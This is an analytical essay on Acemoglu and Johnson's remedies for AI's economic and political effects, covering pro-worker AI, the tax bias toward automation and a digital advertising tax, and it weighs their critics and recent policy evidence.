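# Rebuilding Countervailing Power over AI: Acemoglu and Johnson's Remedies

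## Why a free society needs power on both sides

Economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology study how institutions and technology affect who prospers. They shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with the political scientist James Robinson. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new technology benefits most people only when organized groups can push back against those who direct it, and they apply this argument to artificial intelligence (AI). They want societies to steer AI toward uses that make workers more valuable, tax digital advertising, give people rights over their data, curb the largest technology companies and give workers a stronger voice. Acemoglu has kept this position as AI has improved. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same*, quotes him praising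 AI's recent work on mathematical proofs and also saying, "We need to redirect AI."

Most of these remedies depend on a government strong enough to overrule very rich companies, and a government that strong can also use its power against its own citizens. Acemoglu had already written about that danger with Robinson in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), which is about how a country can have a capable state and stay free. The book suggests a standard for judging the remedies for AI, which is whether society could restrain both the companies and the state.

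### The state, society and the corridor between them

Acemoglu and Robinson call the state Leviathan, a name they take from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and they distinguish three kinds. Under an Absent Leviathan, the state is weak or missing, no one reliably protects people from violence, and communities keep order through restrictive customs. Under a Despotic Leviathan, the state imposes its wishes and society has no way to refuse. Under a Shackled Leviathan, the state can enforce laws and provide services, but an organized society watches it, challenges it and can stop it. In an interview with Prospect, Robinson named Yemen and Lebanon as places where society dominates the state, and China as a place where the state dominates society.

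In *Nobel Laureate*, the text of a speech, Acemoglu (2024) presents the idea as a graph. The horizontal axis measures society's power, meaning people's ability to organize and take part in politics even against resistance. The vertical axis measures the state's power. The narrow corridor is the band in the middle where the two roughly balance. Outside it, the stronger side tends to grow at the expense of the weaker, but both can grow together inside it, partly because they compete and partly because they can cooperate. For example, people will accept higher taxes and more official data-gathering if they know they can stop a politician from raiding the budget or misusing the data.

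The competition between state and society is called the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who says one must run to stay in the same place. As new problems arise, citizens ask more of the state. The Cato Institute lists controlling monopolies among these growing tasks. As the state takes on more, society must also become better organized to keep control of it.

MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty* summarizes Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical example, which begins in 511. The Frankish king Clovis combined what remained of Roman administration with the assemblies through which Germanic tribes had made decisions. This gave rulers a structure for governing while letting their subjects continue to challenge them. In this account, the combination put parts of Europe at the entrance to the corridor, and the struggle between rulers and subjects then continued for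 centuries. King John of England accepted Magna Carta, which limited royal power, only in 1215. Acemoglu concludes that clever constitutions do not protect liberty on their own and that people have to keep mobilizing to defend it.

### Why rising productivity can leave workers behind

*Power and Progress* is about a different kind of complacency, the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages, which Acemoglu and Johnson call the productivity bandwagon. Acemoglu explained the reasoning in a podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Daron Acemoglu on Technology and the Struggle for Shared Prosperity* (2023). On this view, new machinery makes companies more productive, so they want to expand and compete for workers, which raises pay.

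Higher output per worker does not necessarily lead a company to hire more people, because it hires based on what another worker would add to output, which economists call marginal productivity. Acemoglu illustrates the difference with a joke about a factory that employs one man and a dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog keeps the man away from the machines. Output per worker is enormous, but a second man would add nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or to pay the first man well.

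*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) points out that the marginal product of labor does not generally have to rise with output per worker, and that automation (machines taking over tasks that people did) widens the gap between them. The two must rise together in the Cobb-Douglas production function, a common textbook model, because it treats the marginal product as a fixed fraction of output per worker. Suppose output per worker is 100 and the fraction is 0.65, which gives a marginal product of 65. If automation raises output per worker by a fifth, to 120, but cuts the fraction to 0.5, the marginal product falls to 60, putting downward pressure on the market wage.

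Automation can still raise pay if it makes an industry, or its suppliers and customers, grow enough to need more workers. New tasks, meaning work that did not exist before the technology, raise pay more reliably. Even then, workers need bargaining power to get their share of the gains.

Mechanisation both helped and hurt British cotton workers. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 by around 1795. The machines put some spinners out of work, but yarn became so cheap that weaving boomed, and many former spinners took up the handloom. Then factory owners brought in power looms, and handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Fewer than one in ten adult men could vote, and the government stopped workers from bargaining collectively, so the weavers could do little but protest. In 1819 the authorities used force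 to break up a demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people for political reform in Manchester. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament that year that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour, but he had reversed that view in print by 1821.

Coercion partly explains who controls technology, but Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on persuasion in modern democracies. They argue that business leaders win over politicians, journalists and other managers to their vision of progress, and can then choose which machines to build without consulting the people who will work with them. In *The Antidemocratic Turn of Technology, and How We Turn It Back*, published by Porchlight Books, they describe AI entrepreneurs and investors who believe the public does not understand the technology and worries about it needlessly.

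Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the change in outcome to politics as well as to a change in the machines. In *Written Testimony*, Acemoglu (2023) told a US Senate committee that Britain after about 1850 turned toward technologies that gave workers a larger role in production. Parliament extended the vote in steps between 1867 and 1928, legalized trade unions, and abolished the "master and servant" laws that had made it hard to quit a job. Public works brought disease under control in the cities.

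Acemoglu (2025) argues in *Nobel Lecture* that the giant American companies of the late nineteenth century, such as Standard Oil and Carnegie Steel, might have come to dominate both the economy and politics. But Progressive Era reformers passed antitrust laws, created the federal income tax and the Federal Reserve, and gave workers more scope to bargain collectively. After the Second World War, companies automated quickly but also created new technical and clerical work, and the pay of less educated workers grew faster than that of college graduates. Acemoglu dates the breakdown of this pattern to about 1980, when firms began to use digital technology mostly for automation and unions weakened.

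### Countervailing power and the three-part formula

Acemoglu and Johnson call the missing ingredient countervailing power, meaning organized power that can limit what a dominant group does, whether it comes from unions, voters, civil society or rival firms. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith popularized the phrase in *American Capitalism* (1952). He mainly meant that power on one side of a market tends to produce opposing power on the other, as when unions form to face large employers or chain stores bargain with large manufacturers, with the government helping where this fails to happen. Acemoglu and Johnson are less confident that opposing power will appear, and in the history they recount, people had to fight for it.

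Acemoglu and Johnson take their three-part formula from the Progressive reformers: change the narrative about what technology is for, build countervailing power, and adopt policies. In the Democracy Paradox interview, Acemoglu added a first step, deciding what people want from machines, and called the programme "our weakest point" because nobody has a simple, sure solution. The proposals in Chapter 11 of their book include subsidies for worker-friendly technology, more equal taxation of labour and capital, data rights and data unions, a digital advertising tax, a possible breakup of the largest technology companies, and new forms of worker voice. Acemoglu admitted that the effects of such policies are uncertain because they depend on institutions that nobody has yet built.

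### How far the two books fit together

Acemoglu himself has applied the corridor to AI, saying that "its current trajectory is concerning for democracy and liberty." In the 2024 speech he argued that AI helps despotic governments watch their citizens and suppress dissent, and that it distorts political debate in democracies. He also cited *Power and Progress* on a slower danger, that if automation keeps most people from sharing in growth, they lose trust in democratic institutions. That trust helps keep a country inside the corridor.

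The framework fits companies less closely. Acemoglu's vertical axis covers state institutions and the economic and political elites who control them, so a technology company that dictates its own regulation belongs on the state's side of the graph. A company that only decides what to build, without help from officials, has no obvious place on it. *The Narrow Corridor* argues that society must shackle the state, and applying that argument to companies is a reader's extension of the book.

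Acemoglu and Robinson define liberty as freedom from domination by other people as well as by rulers, so it is reasonable to extend their argument about the state and society to companies. But adding companies changes the problem. Companies have no armies, and their customers and employees can sometimes leave. Societies usually rely on the state to restrain companies, and each new power over companies makes the state stronger, so society must also grow stronger to keep the state in check.

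Acemoglu's Nobel lecture uses a different diagram to formally connect his work on institutions with his work on technology. It plots the well-being of a rich group against that of a poor group and draws a frontier through the best combinations a society can reach. When unions weaken, society moves along the frontier to a point that favors the rich. Inventors and investors then respond to the new balance of power, and the frontier itself tilts in favor of the rich. AI could push the frontier outward if companies use it to make workers more productive, or inward if they automate work that people still do better. The diagram also accounts for resistance to reform, since a powerful group may block a change that would enlarge the whole economy because it fears losing political control afterwards.

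### What the critics dispute

The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review*, offers a simpler explanation for stagnant wages in early industrial Britain, that productivity was barely growing. He relies on figures from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, which show real wages rising about 12 percent and output per worker about 16 percent between 1770 and 1820. Profits took a growing share of national income, but that share came from landowners' rents. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, found that labour's share changed little. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, adds that even slow wage growth may count as a good result when the population was surging.

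Acemoglu told the Senate that the first hundred years of the Industrial Revolution were "simply awful for the working classes", but in their 2024 paper he and Johnson concede that historians still debate the general course of wages. They call only the collapse in weaving incontrovertible. That collapse shows that automation can ruin a large skilled trade while the country gets richer, which is enough to refute the strong form of the bandwagon claim, but it doesn't show that automation held down British wages in general. The dates are also awkward for their argument, because they place the turn to wider prosperity at around 1850, and the earliest of the voting reforms Acemoglu cites came in 1867.

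Smith's comparison with Asia is a stronger objection. Chinese garment workers used descendants of the same British machines while their wages rose steeply, and incomes in Bangladesh have tripled since 1990. Acemoglu and Johnson can answer that an industry raises wages if it expands fast enough, as spinning did for the early weavers. That answer defends their account of technology but somewhat weakens their account of power, since Chinese workers had neither free elections nor independent unions.

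Some of the book's other cases are weak. Acemoglu and Johnson list artificial fertilizer among inventions that brought nothing like shared prosperity, because the same chemistry led to poison gas. Smith replies that, by common estimates, the fertilizer keeps about half of humanity alive. They also credit Henry Ford with a more cooperative approach to his workers, but Smith points to the violence Ford's company used against union organizers. On the United States since the 1970s, the two sides are partly arguing about different things. Smith is right that average hourly compensation, including benefits, kept rising, but Acemoglu's evidence is about particular groups, above all men without college degrees, whose real earnings fell.

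Both reviews reject the argument about persuasion. Smith objects that Acemoglu and Johnson define power so broadly that it includes both winning an open debate and owning slaves. In *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress*, Reason's reviewer doubts that technology leaders have mesmerized anyone, given years of hostile press coverage and the many pressure groups already attacking the industry. Some evidence suggests that ideas inside companies matter. Acemoglu and two colleagues found that chief executives with a business education pay lower wages, which the researchers attribute to the doctrine that firms exist for their shareholders. But this finding concerns managers, not the public. If the public distrusts the technology companies and the companies build what they like anyway, ownership and money explain their control better than persuasion does.

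The most important objection to the remedies concerns whether unions or governments can influence which technologies companies choose. Smith found no case in the book of either pushing a company toward a different technology for the workers' benefit. American unions in the 1960s bargained for training on machines that management had already chosen. Reason's reviewer adds that nobody can sort inventions into good and bad ones in advance. Acemoglu's best reply is probably Japan, where manufacturers adopted robots early, found that quality fell when they removed people, and redesigned production so that people and robots worked together. Smith notes that Japanese manufacturing wages have still fallen since the early 1990s. Japan suggests that companies can put similar machines to different uses, but the Japanese firms changed course to protect quality, without a union or ministry forcing them.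 In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu himself wrote that there is "currently very little work on the political economy of technology choices."

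## Changing what AI is built to do

Critics of *Power and Progress* complained that the book never showed how anyone could push companies toward technology that helps workers. Acemoglu and Johnson have since taken up that problem with David Autor, an MIT economist who studies how computers change jobs. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026) defines technology as pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. The three economists argue that the market supplies too little of it and list nine policy directions.

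### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

The paper's main example is the aircraft mechanic. The United States had about 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. The job requires special training and federal certification. The paper describes three hypothetical AI tools that an airline might buy.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through a repair. Maintenance becomes cheaper, and the airline no longer needs to pay for a mechanic's knowledge. Mechanics' pay falls even if airlines hire more of them, because almost anyone can now do the job.

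The AMT Assistant helps trained mechanics by analyzing photographs and diagnostic data, recommending tests, completing paperwork and generating practice cases. Mechanics can handle rare faults that they could not before. But novices also learn faster, so they start to compete for work that only veterans used to do.

AMT Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft. Hardly anyone does that work yet, so the tool creates demand for new expertise without taking anything from existing workers. The authors admit that this makes it unusual.

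In all three cases, pay depends on whether expertise is both useful and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but a crossing guard needs a few days of training and earns around $40,000 a year, while a controller needs years of it and earns about $145,000.

### Why only new tasks count

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technology into five types, which they illustrate mostly with the work of electricians.

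| Type of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls | No |
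| Expertise-leveling | Device that lets a technician read blood oxygen | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Ethernet, fiber optics, occupancy sensors | Rises | Rises | Yes |

A better tool may or may not benefit the worker who uses it, because higher output can push down the price of the work. An electrician who installs 20 percent more cable at a price 25 percent lower takes in 10 percent less money. Expertise-leveling tools have a different drawback. Measuring blood oxygen once took someone to draw the blood, a laboratory technician to analyze it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The pulse oximeter let a medical technician do it alone, which helped the technician but made the others' skills less scarce.

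Fiber optics and networked buildings, by contrast, required knowledge that no electrician had needed before. This kind of change has been very large over time. The paper cites an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

New tasks do not necessarily go to the people whose old tasks disappear. Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in factories and offices at about the same rate as existing work there. After 1980, automation removed mostly production and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree. So even technology that creates new tasks, the one type the authors call unambiguously pro-worker, may do little for a displaced machine operator.

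Their real examples are also less clear-cut than the imaginary ones. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, has an AI assistant that reportedly halved the time its engineers spend on maintenance reports. The authors expect it to raise demand for engineers and electricians, but they have no wage data, and a tool that halves the time a task takes could also let a company employ fewer people.

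### Why companies may choose automation anyway

A tool that makes workers more productive should also make money for their employer, so Acemoglu and Johnson need to explain why companies would neglect it. They concede that nobody has good estimates of how much AI investment goes to each type of technology. Their view that too little goes to pro-worker tools rests on anecdotes and informal judgment.

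Their best-supported explanation concerns rents, which are the part of workers' pay above what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a company has 100 to divide between its staff and its shareholders. The staff have rare knowledge of a successful product and receive 60, though they would earn 45 in other jobs. Managers then install a system that makes the staff easy to replace. It works slightly worse, so the total falls to 95, but pay falls to 45. Shareholders now receive 50 instead of 40, even though the company has become less productive. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo have found evidence that firms aim automation at tasks with high rents.

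This explanation poses a problem for Acemoglu and Johnson's wider program. A union that wins higher pay gives managers a stronger reason to automate, and the paper itself says that managers in conflict with a union may want to do so. Bargaining over pay alone could therefore speed up the automation that Acemoglu and Johnson want to slow.

Developers have their own incentives to keep building automation software. The leading AI companies already have the skills, products and customers for it, which makes the next automation product easier to develop and sell than something unfamiliar. Economists call this path dependence. Start-ups follow the same route if they build on the large companies' systems or hope to be bought by one. But the authors expect the market to correct at least part of this if customers would profit from pro-worker tools, so path dependence may explain only a delay in developing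 them.

The last explanation is the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. The authors say this goal has become an ideology in computer science and draws talent away from tools that would assist people. It also affects the companies that buy AI, since an employer who expects AGI within a few years has little reason to invest in tools for workers. Whether that is a mistake depends on how soon AGI arrives, and the authors believe it is distant.

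### What governments could buy, fund and permit

Acemoglu and Johnson put health care and education first because American governments already pay for much of both. In 2023, government insurance programs paid $2.1 trillion of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending, and public money covers about 92 percent of spending on schools. Officials could set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers, buy tools that meet those goals, and change what Medicare and Medicaid pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with AI's help.

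The paper uses electronic health records to show how quickly government incentives can work. A 2009 law rewarded hospitals that adopted them and penalized those that did not, and the share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in under a decade. That is good evidence that public money can spread a technology. But officials knew what they wanted hospitals to install and could check that they had done so, whereas it is much harder to decide whether an AI tool makes a nurse's expertise more valuable.

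Governments would need their own AI specialists to make such decisions, and Acemoglu and colleagues say the country lacks them. They propose a federal AI division to advise other agencies. Acemoglu had gone further in his Senate testimony, suggesting a research agency modeled on the National Institutes of Health.

Research grants could pay for work on how people and AI make decisions together. This is a scientific problem because some combinations of person and machine perform worse than either alone. Federal agencies spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which the authors think is enough to make a difference. But companies spend far more, and industry hired almost 70 percent of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004.

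Acemoglu and Johnson would also use prize competitions, so that officials could reward results without choosing a winner at the start. Acemoglu's precedent is DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose contests helped produce self-driving cars. Those contests steered private research, but they are an awkward model here because self-driving cars could, according to the 2026 paper, end the work of ride-hailing drivers.

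Looser licensing would let workers do more of what the new tools make possible. A nurse practitioner with good diagnostic software might safely do more of a doctor's work, but state rules often forbid it, and the American Medical Association has resisted changing those rules for decades. The other three directions in the paper are antitrust enforcement, a stronger voice for workers, and legal protection against "expertise theft", the use of people's work to train AI that may replace them.

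### Taxing workers and machines

The tax proposal applies to every industry. In his testimony, Acemoglu put the tax burden at 25 to 30 percent for employing someone and about 5 percent for investing in equipment or computers. Suppose a worker costs 100 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs 115. With a 27.5 percent tax on the worker and a 5 percent tax on the machine, the worker costs 127.5 and the machine about 121. The firm buys the machine, although it uses 15 percent more resources. If both faced the same rate, the firm would keep the worker.

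The sums are only an illustration, because real taxes on capital fall on a machine's return rather than its price. They also show a limit of the proposal, since equal tax rates no longer save the job once the machine costs less than 100 before tax.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) did the detailed work behind these figures in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* They estimated that the effective tax rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax law, while the rate on labor stayed at 25.5 percent or more. In their model of the economy, the best rates are about 18 percent for labor and 27 percent for capital. Labor's rate is lower because other problems in the job market, such as bargaining between workers and firms, already keep employment too low.

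In the model, moving from the taxes of the 2010s to these rates raises employment by 4.02 percent. If Congress would not go that far, a tax on automation, alone or with a small cut in other taxes, would still raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 percent. An automation tax of about 10 percent stops a firm from automating a task unless the machine cuts the cost of that task by more than the tax rate. The worker keeps the job, and the economy loses little output because a machine that is barely cheaper than a worker adds little.

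Nobody has observed these effects, and they depend heavily on how much saving and investment fall when taxes on capital rise. In the discussion published with Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, the economist Robert Hall suggested that if investors were extremely sensitive to the tax, the best rate would be only about 10 percent, which was already the rate in the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that the best studies find a much weaker response. Lawrence Katz, another economist, doubted that tax officials could tell which investments replace workers in which tasks, and Eric Zwick predicted that an automation tax would create a lot of work for accountants.

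Congress has since moved in the opposite direction. Businesses normally deduct the cost of a machine from their taxable income over several years. Bonus depreciation lets them deduct more of it in the first year, which is worth more because they save the tax sooner. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation*, a summary of the 2020 paper, highlights cutting bonus depreciation as a way to reduce the bias. The allowance had fallen to 40 percent by 2025, but that year's budget law restored it to 100 percent for equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). The change is permanent and covers qualifying property that businesses acquired after January 19, 2025, according to IRS guidance (2026). The law also made immediate deduction permanent for domestic research and development, as the Tax Foundation notes. The Tax Policy Center's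 *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* estimates that the law cut the effective tax rate on new corporate investment by an average of 6 percentage points in 2025.

Supporters of the change say that it treats workers and machines alike. Garrett Watson, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, argues that because employers already deduct wages in the year they pay them, they should be able to do the same with equipment. He is right about the tax on business income. But most of the burden that Acemoglu measures comes from payroll taxes and personal income taxes on wages, and deducting a machine faster does not reduce those.

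Full deduction also weakens one of the fixes Acemoglu offered the Senate, a higher corporate income tax. If the government takes a fifth of the profit from a machine but also bears a fifth of its cost at the start, a machine worth buying before tax is still worth buying after it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a similar point with a model in which firms automate too much. In the model, the same amount of automation maximizes both a firm's profit π and the share it keeps after tax, (1 − *t*)π, so a tax on profits raises money without changing how much the firm automates. A tax on each automated task would change that amount, but it would again raise Katz's problem of identifying the tasks.

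*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes more narrowly that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once the technology leads office and professional workers to consider manual jobs.

Cutting payroll taxes looks like the most practical option left. It would make workers cheaper to employ without requiring officials to judge any technology. But the recommended rates from the 2020 model would remove the payroll tax almost entirely, and the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

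### The precedent of renewable energy

*Power and Progress* uses renewable energy to show that a society can redirect technology. Fossil fuels were once far cheaper than renewables, and their technology was far more developed. Environmental movements changed what the public wanted, governments subsidized wind and solar power and in some places taxed carbon, and companies then improved the cleaner technologies enough to compete with fossil fuels on price. This fits the book's formula of a new narrative, organized pressure and policy.

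Acemoglu and colleagues' tax paper supplies some theory for the comparison. Earlier research by Acemoglu and others found that when dirty technologies start far ahead, governments should subsidize clean research as well as tax pollution. The same may be true of automation. Developers collect only part of the value their inventions create, so they can neglect a direction that would be better for society. If decades of favorable taxes have already pushed research toward automation, equal taxes alone would come too late to correct that, and the government would also need to subsidize research that creates new tasks. The tax paper does not estimate how large the subsidy should be.

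Renewable energy is convincing evidence that public policy can change what private engineers work on, but it is less helpful as a guide to what a government should subsidize in AI. Officials can measure carbon emissions and kilowatt-hours, and a solar panel is equally clean whoever owns it. The effect of an AI tool may depend on who uses it, as two examples in the 2026 paper suggest. Empowerment Companion, an app for cleaners, gives advice during a job and checks the finished work by camera. Amazon's Flex app hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two apps use much the same technology and differ in what the employer intends. They cannot say whether employers will eventually use the first app like the second, so a subsidy for the cleaners' app could end up paying for surveillance.

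### Can anyone identify pro-worker AI in advance?

The economist Joshua Gans challenged both the diagnosis and the definition in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* (2023). He disputed the book's claim that AI would mostly bring "so-so" automation, which replaces workers without raising productivity much. He argued that companies will adopt AI only when the gains are large, because they have to reorganize themselves to use it. He also saw no evidence that companies undervalue experienced staff. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves note in the book that demand for radiologists had grown even though AI experts had said that hospitals should stop training them.

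Gans's point about productivity has held up well, and the 2026 paper now calls AI's capacity to automate work "beyond doubt". But large average gains do not rule out waste where a machine barely outperforms a worker, as in the tax argument, or where managers gain even when the company as a whole does not, as in the rent argument.

Gans's 2026 essay on the paper criticizes its definition of pro-worker technology. He sees a contradiction in asking technology to expand what workers can do and also to make their expertise more valuable, because expertise is valuable partly when few people have it. Education spreads skills, so by the paper's definition it is an expertise-leveling technology with an ambiguous effect on workers. Yet nobody thinks that teaching everyone to read was bad for workers. One possible reply is that "ambiguous" does not mean harmful, and the paper does say that technologies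 outside its definition may still be good for society. But several of its own policies, including looser licensing and more work for nurse practitioners, would promote expertise-leveling, so in practice it supports a broader range of technology than the one type it calls unambiguously pro-worker.

Gans mainly objects that nobody can predict what a technology will do to jobs. The authors present an AI aid for teachers as pro-worker because it would let teachers tailor their help to each pupil. He likes the idea, but notes that it might also allow less skilled people to teach. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, agrees. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (AEI, 2026) notes that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and kept tellers for other work. Spreadsheets led to new careers in financial analysis, and GPS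 made ride-hailing possible. If officials had tried to protect existing jobs, they might have prevented these new kinds of work.

The ride-hailing example shows that part of this dispute is about whose gains should count. AEI sees new jobs in ride-hailing. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that it opened driving to millions of people, but also report that the average earnings of taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67 to 55 percent of the national average between 2000 and 2018. Even a government that had foreseen all this perfectly would still have had to choose whether to help the newcomers or protect the existing drivers.

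Gans and AEI both ask what the market is getting wrong. With pollution the answer was clear, because companies did not pay for the damage they caused. Acemoglu and Johnson have a better answer for AI than their critics acknowledge. The tax system makes workers look more expensive relative to machines than they really are, and officials can correct that without predicting which technologies will help workers. The rent argument describes a second market failure, but one where officials have no simple price to correct.

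On prediction, the authors concede that it is hard to target pro-worker technology "in the abstract". Their best reply is that governments can do it in particular sectors. Medicare and public schools already have to decide what to pay for, and those decisions influence what developers build. A school system could try several tools, see whether teachers do better and more demanding work with them, and stop buying the ones that fail. This is a reasonable way to proceed without predicting which tools will help workers. It would help much less in warehouses, call centers and offices, where private employers choose the tools and usually have no reason to report what happened to the workers.

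## Changing how technology companies earn money and hold power

Acemoglu and Johnson also want to change how the largest technology companies earn money, which better public purchasing and fairer taxes on labor would not do. They think a company that sells advertising will use AI to hold people's attention and collect their data. They want to tax that advertising, give people rights over their data and use antitrust law against the companies that dominate the market.

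### A tax that companies are supposed to avoid

In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024), Acemoglu and Johnson propose a 50 percent tax on digital advertising revenue once it passes $500 million a year. Advertisers pay for attention, so platforms can profit by provoking outrage, envy and fear, which hold attention well. They blame this business model for harm to teenagers' mental health and for Facebook's role in spreading hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. They expect AI to make such manipulation cheaper and more personal.

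The tax falls on revenue because a multinational can report its profits in a country that barely taxes them, but it is much harder to disguise where people saw an ad. The tax would at first apply only to American revenue and would exempt subscriptions. Acemoglu and Johnson mainly want platforms to start charging their users, so if the tax worked perfectly it would raise very little money.

The article does not specify whether the tax applies to all of a platform's revenue or only to the part above $500 million. A platform that earns $2 billion a year from American advertising would owe $1 billion if the tax covers all of its revenue, but $750 million if it covers only the part above the threshold. The article's wording favors the smaller bill, since it describes a high rate "above some low threshold of revenues". Taxing all revenue would also mean that a company owes $250 million as soon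 as it earns one dollar over the threshold, which would hurt the growing firms that the threshold is supposed to protect.

The economist Paul Romer had already proposed a graduated version, which charges nothing on the first $5 billion and more than 70 percent on revenue above $60 billion, so the $2 billion platform would pay nothing. Romer wants large companies to split up if they won't give up advertising. Under his rates, a company with $60 billion in revenue owes about $22 billion, but two companies with $30 billion each owe only $10 billion between them. Under the flat tax, the same split would cut the bill only from $29.75 billion to $29.5 billion, which gives a company little reason to split. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this because they think small platforms built on advertising can do the same damage as large ones.

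### Would users be better off paying?

Acemoglu has also made a formal case for the tax. In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (2025), Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues model a platform that can charge its users, show them ads or do both. In the model, ads give users real information about whether a product suits them, but sometimes make a bad match look good. Sophisticated users know how often this happens, while naive users underestimate it.

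Suppose a product suits half of all users, and its ad appeals to 80 percent of the people it suits and 40 percent of the people it doesn't. Out of 100 users, 60 like the ad, and the product suits 40 of them, so a sophisticated user who likes the ad puts the chance that the product suits them at about 67 percent. A naive user who thinks the ad appeals to only 10 percent of the people the product doesn't suit puts the chance at about 89 percent, and buys too much. The seller can then raise its price, which sophisticated users also have to pay.

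Competition does not solve the problem of manipulative ads, because naive users think the ads are useful and willingly choose services with more of them. In the model, a rival platform can reduce the number of ads, but each ad is just as manipulative.

A flat tax on advertising revenue makes users better off if the rate is high enough to move the platform from ads to subscriptions. If a platform would earn 100 from ads and 60 from subscriptions, a 5 percent tax still leaves it with 95 from ads, so it has no reason to switch. It switches only when the tax passes 40 percent. These figures are illustrative. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the real threshold, so the 50 percent rate in the policy article is a judgment.

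The model also supports the tax for a different reason than the article does. In the model, users are harmed because they overpay for products. The platform's content is held fixed, so the model can't show whether subscriptions would reduce hatred or addiction.

The best evidence against the tax comes from *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with 1,810 American Facebook users. A browser extension hid most ads for some users and replaced targeted ads with untargeted ones for others. Hiding 82 percent of the ads raised time on the site by only 6 percent. Users whose ads became less relevant eventually spent 13 percent less time there. The researchers then simulated a switch to subscriptions and found that users would be worse off, because they mind paying money much more than they mind seeing ads.

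This is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that users would welcome a subscription. It is weaker evidence that ads are harmless, since the naive users in Acemoglu's model also tolerate ads happily. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also hold content quality constant, and they cite other research in which pursuing engagement leads platforms to favor toxic material. A tax could still be worthwhile if it improved what people see, but many users would probably see it as a new charge for something that used to be free.

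### Small taxes and who paid them

No government has tried a rate close to 50 percent. European countries have digital services taxes, which usually cover online marketplaces and other services as well as advertising. Euronews' *Taxing tech* (2026) puts the usual rate at 3 to 5 percent, with Hungary's 7.5 percent the highest. Germany's Greens have proposed 10 percent. CCIA, an industry lobby that opposes these taxes, estimates in its *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026) that even at low rates, Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria collected about $3.6 billion from them in 2025.

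Much of that money came from the companies' customers. Google's *Country-specific fees in Display & Video 360* lists a 5 percent surcharge for ads shown in Austria, equal to the Austrian tax rate. Meta absorbed the taxes until 2026, when it told advertisers it would add fees of 2 to 5 percent from July 1. An advertiser who buys $100 of ads in Italy now pays $103, according to Accounting Today's *Meta hikes fees for advertisers to cover Europe's digital taxes*. Muddasani and Langenmayr (2025) found in *Navigating the Amazon* that Amazon raised its fees by only about half the amount of the tax, and that sellers passed most of the increase on to shoppers.

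Critics of digital taxes treat this as proof that the taxes fail. That is fair if the goal is to make technology companies pay more, but Acemoglu and Johnson want to make advertising less attractive, and higher ad prices would help with that. For their goal, the size of the tax matters a great deal. To keep $100 after a 3 percent tax, a platform must charge about $103, which most advertisers will accept. With a 50 percent tax, it must charge $200, and many advertisers would leave. Europe's experience therefore shows who pays a small tax, but it provides very little evidence about whether a large one would change the business.

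Maryland's digital advertising tax, the first in an American state, reached 10 percent for the largest companies. The Maryland Tax Court struck it down on August 14, 2026. By then the state had collected about $535.5 million from it since 2022, according to Avalara (2026). The court found that the tax violated the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that bars states from taxing online business in ways they don't tax similar business offline, according to Alston & Bird's *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Digital Advertising Gross Revenues Tax* (2026). Maryland did not tax billboards or newspaper ads. The court also objected that the rate rose with a company's worldwide revenue, which has little to do with Maryland. It ordered refunds with interest for Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock.

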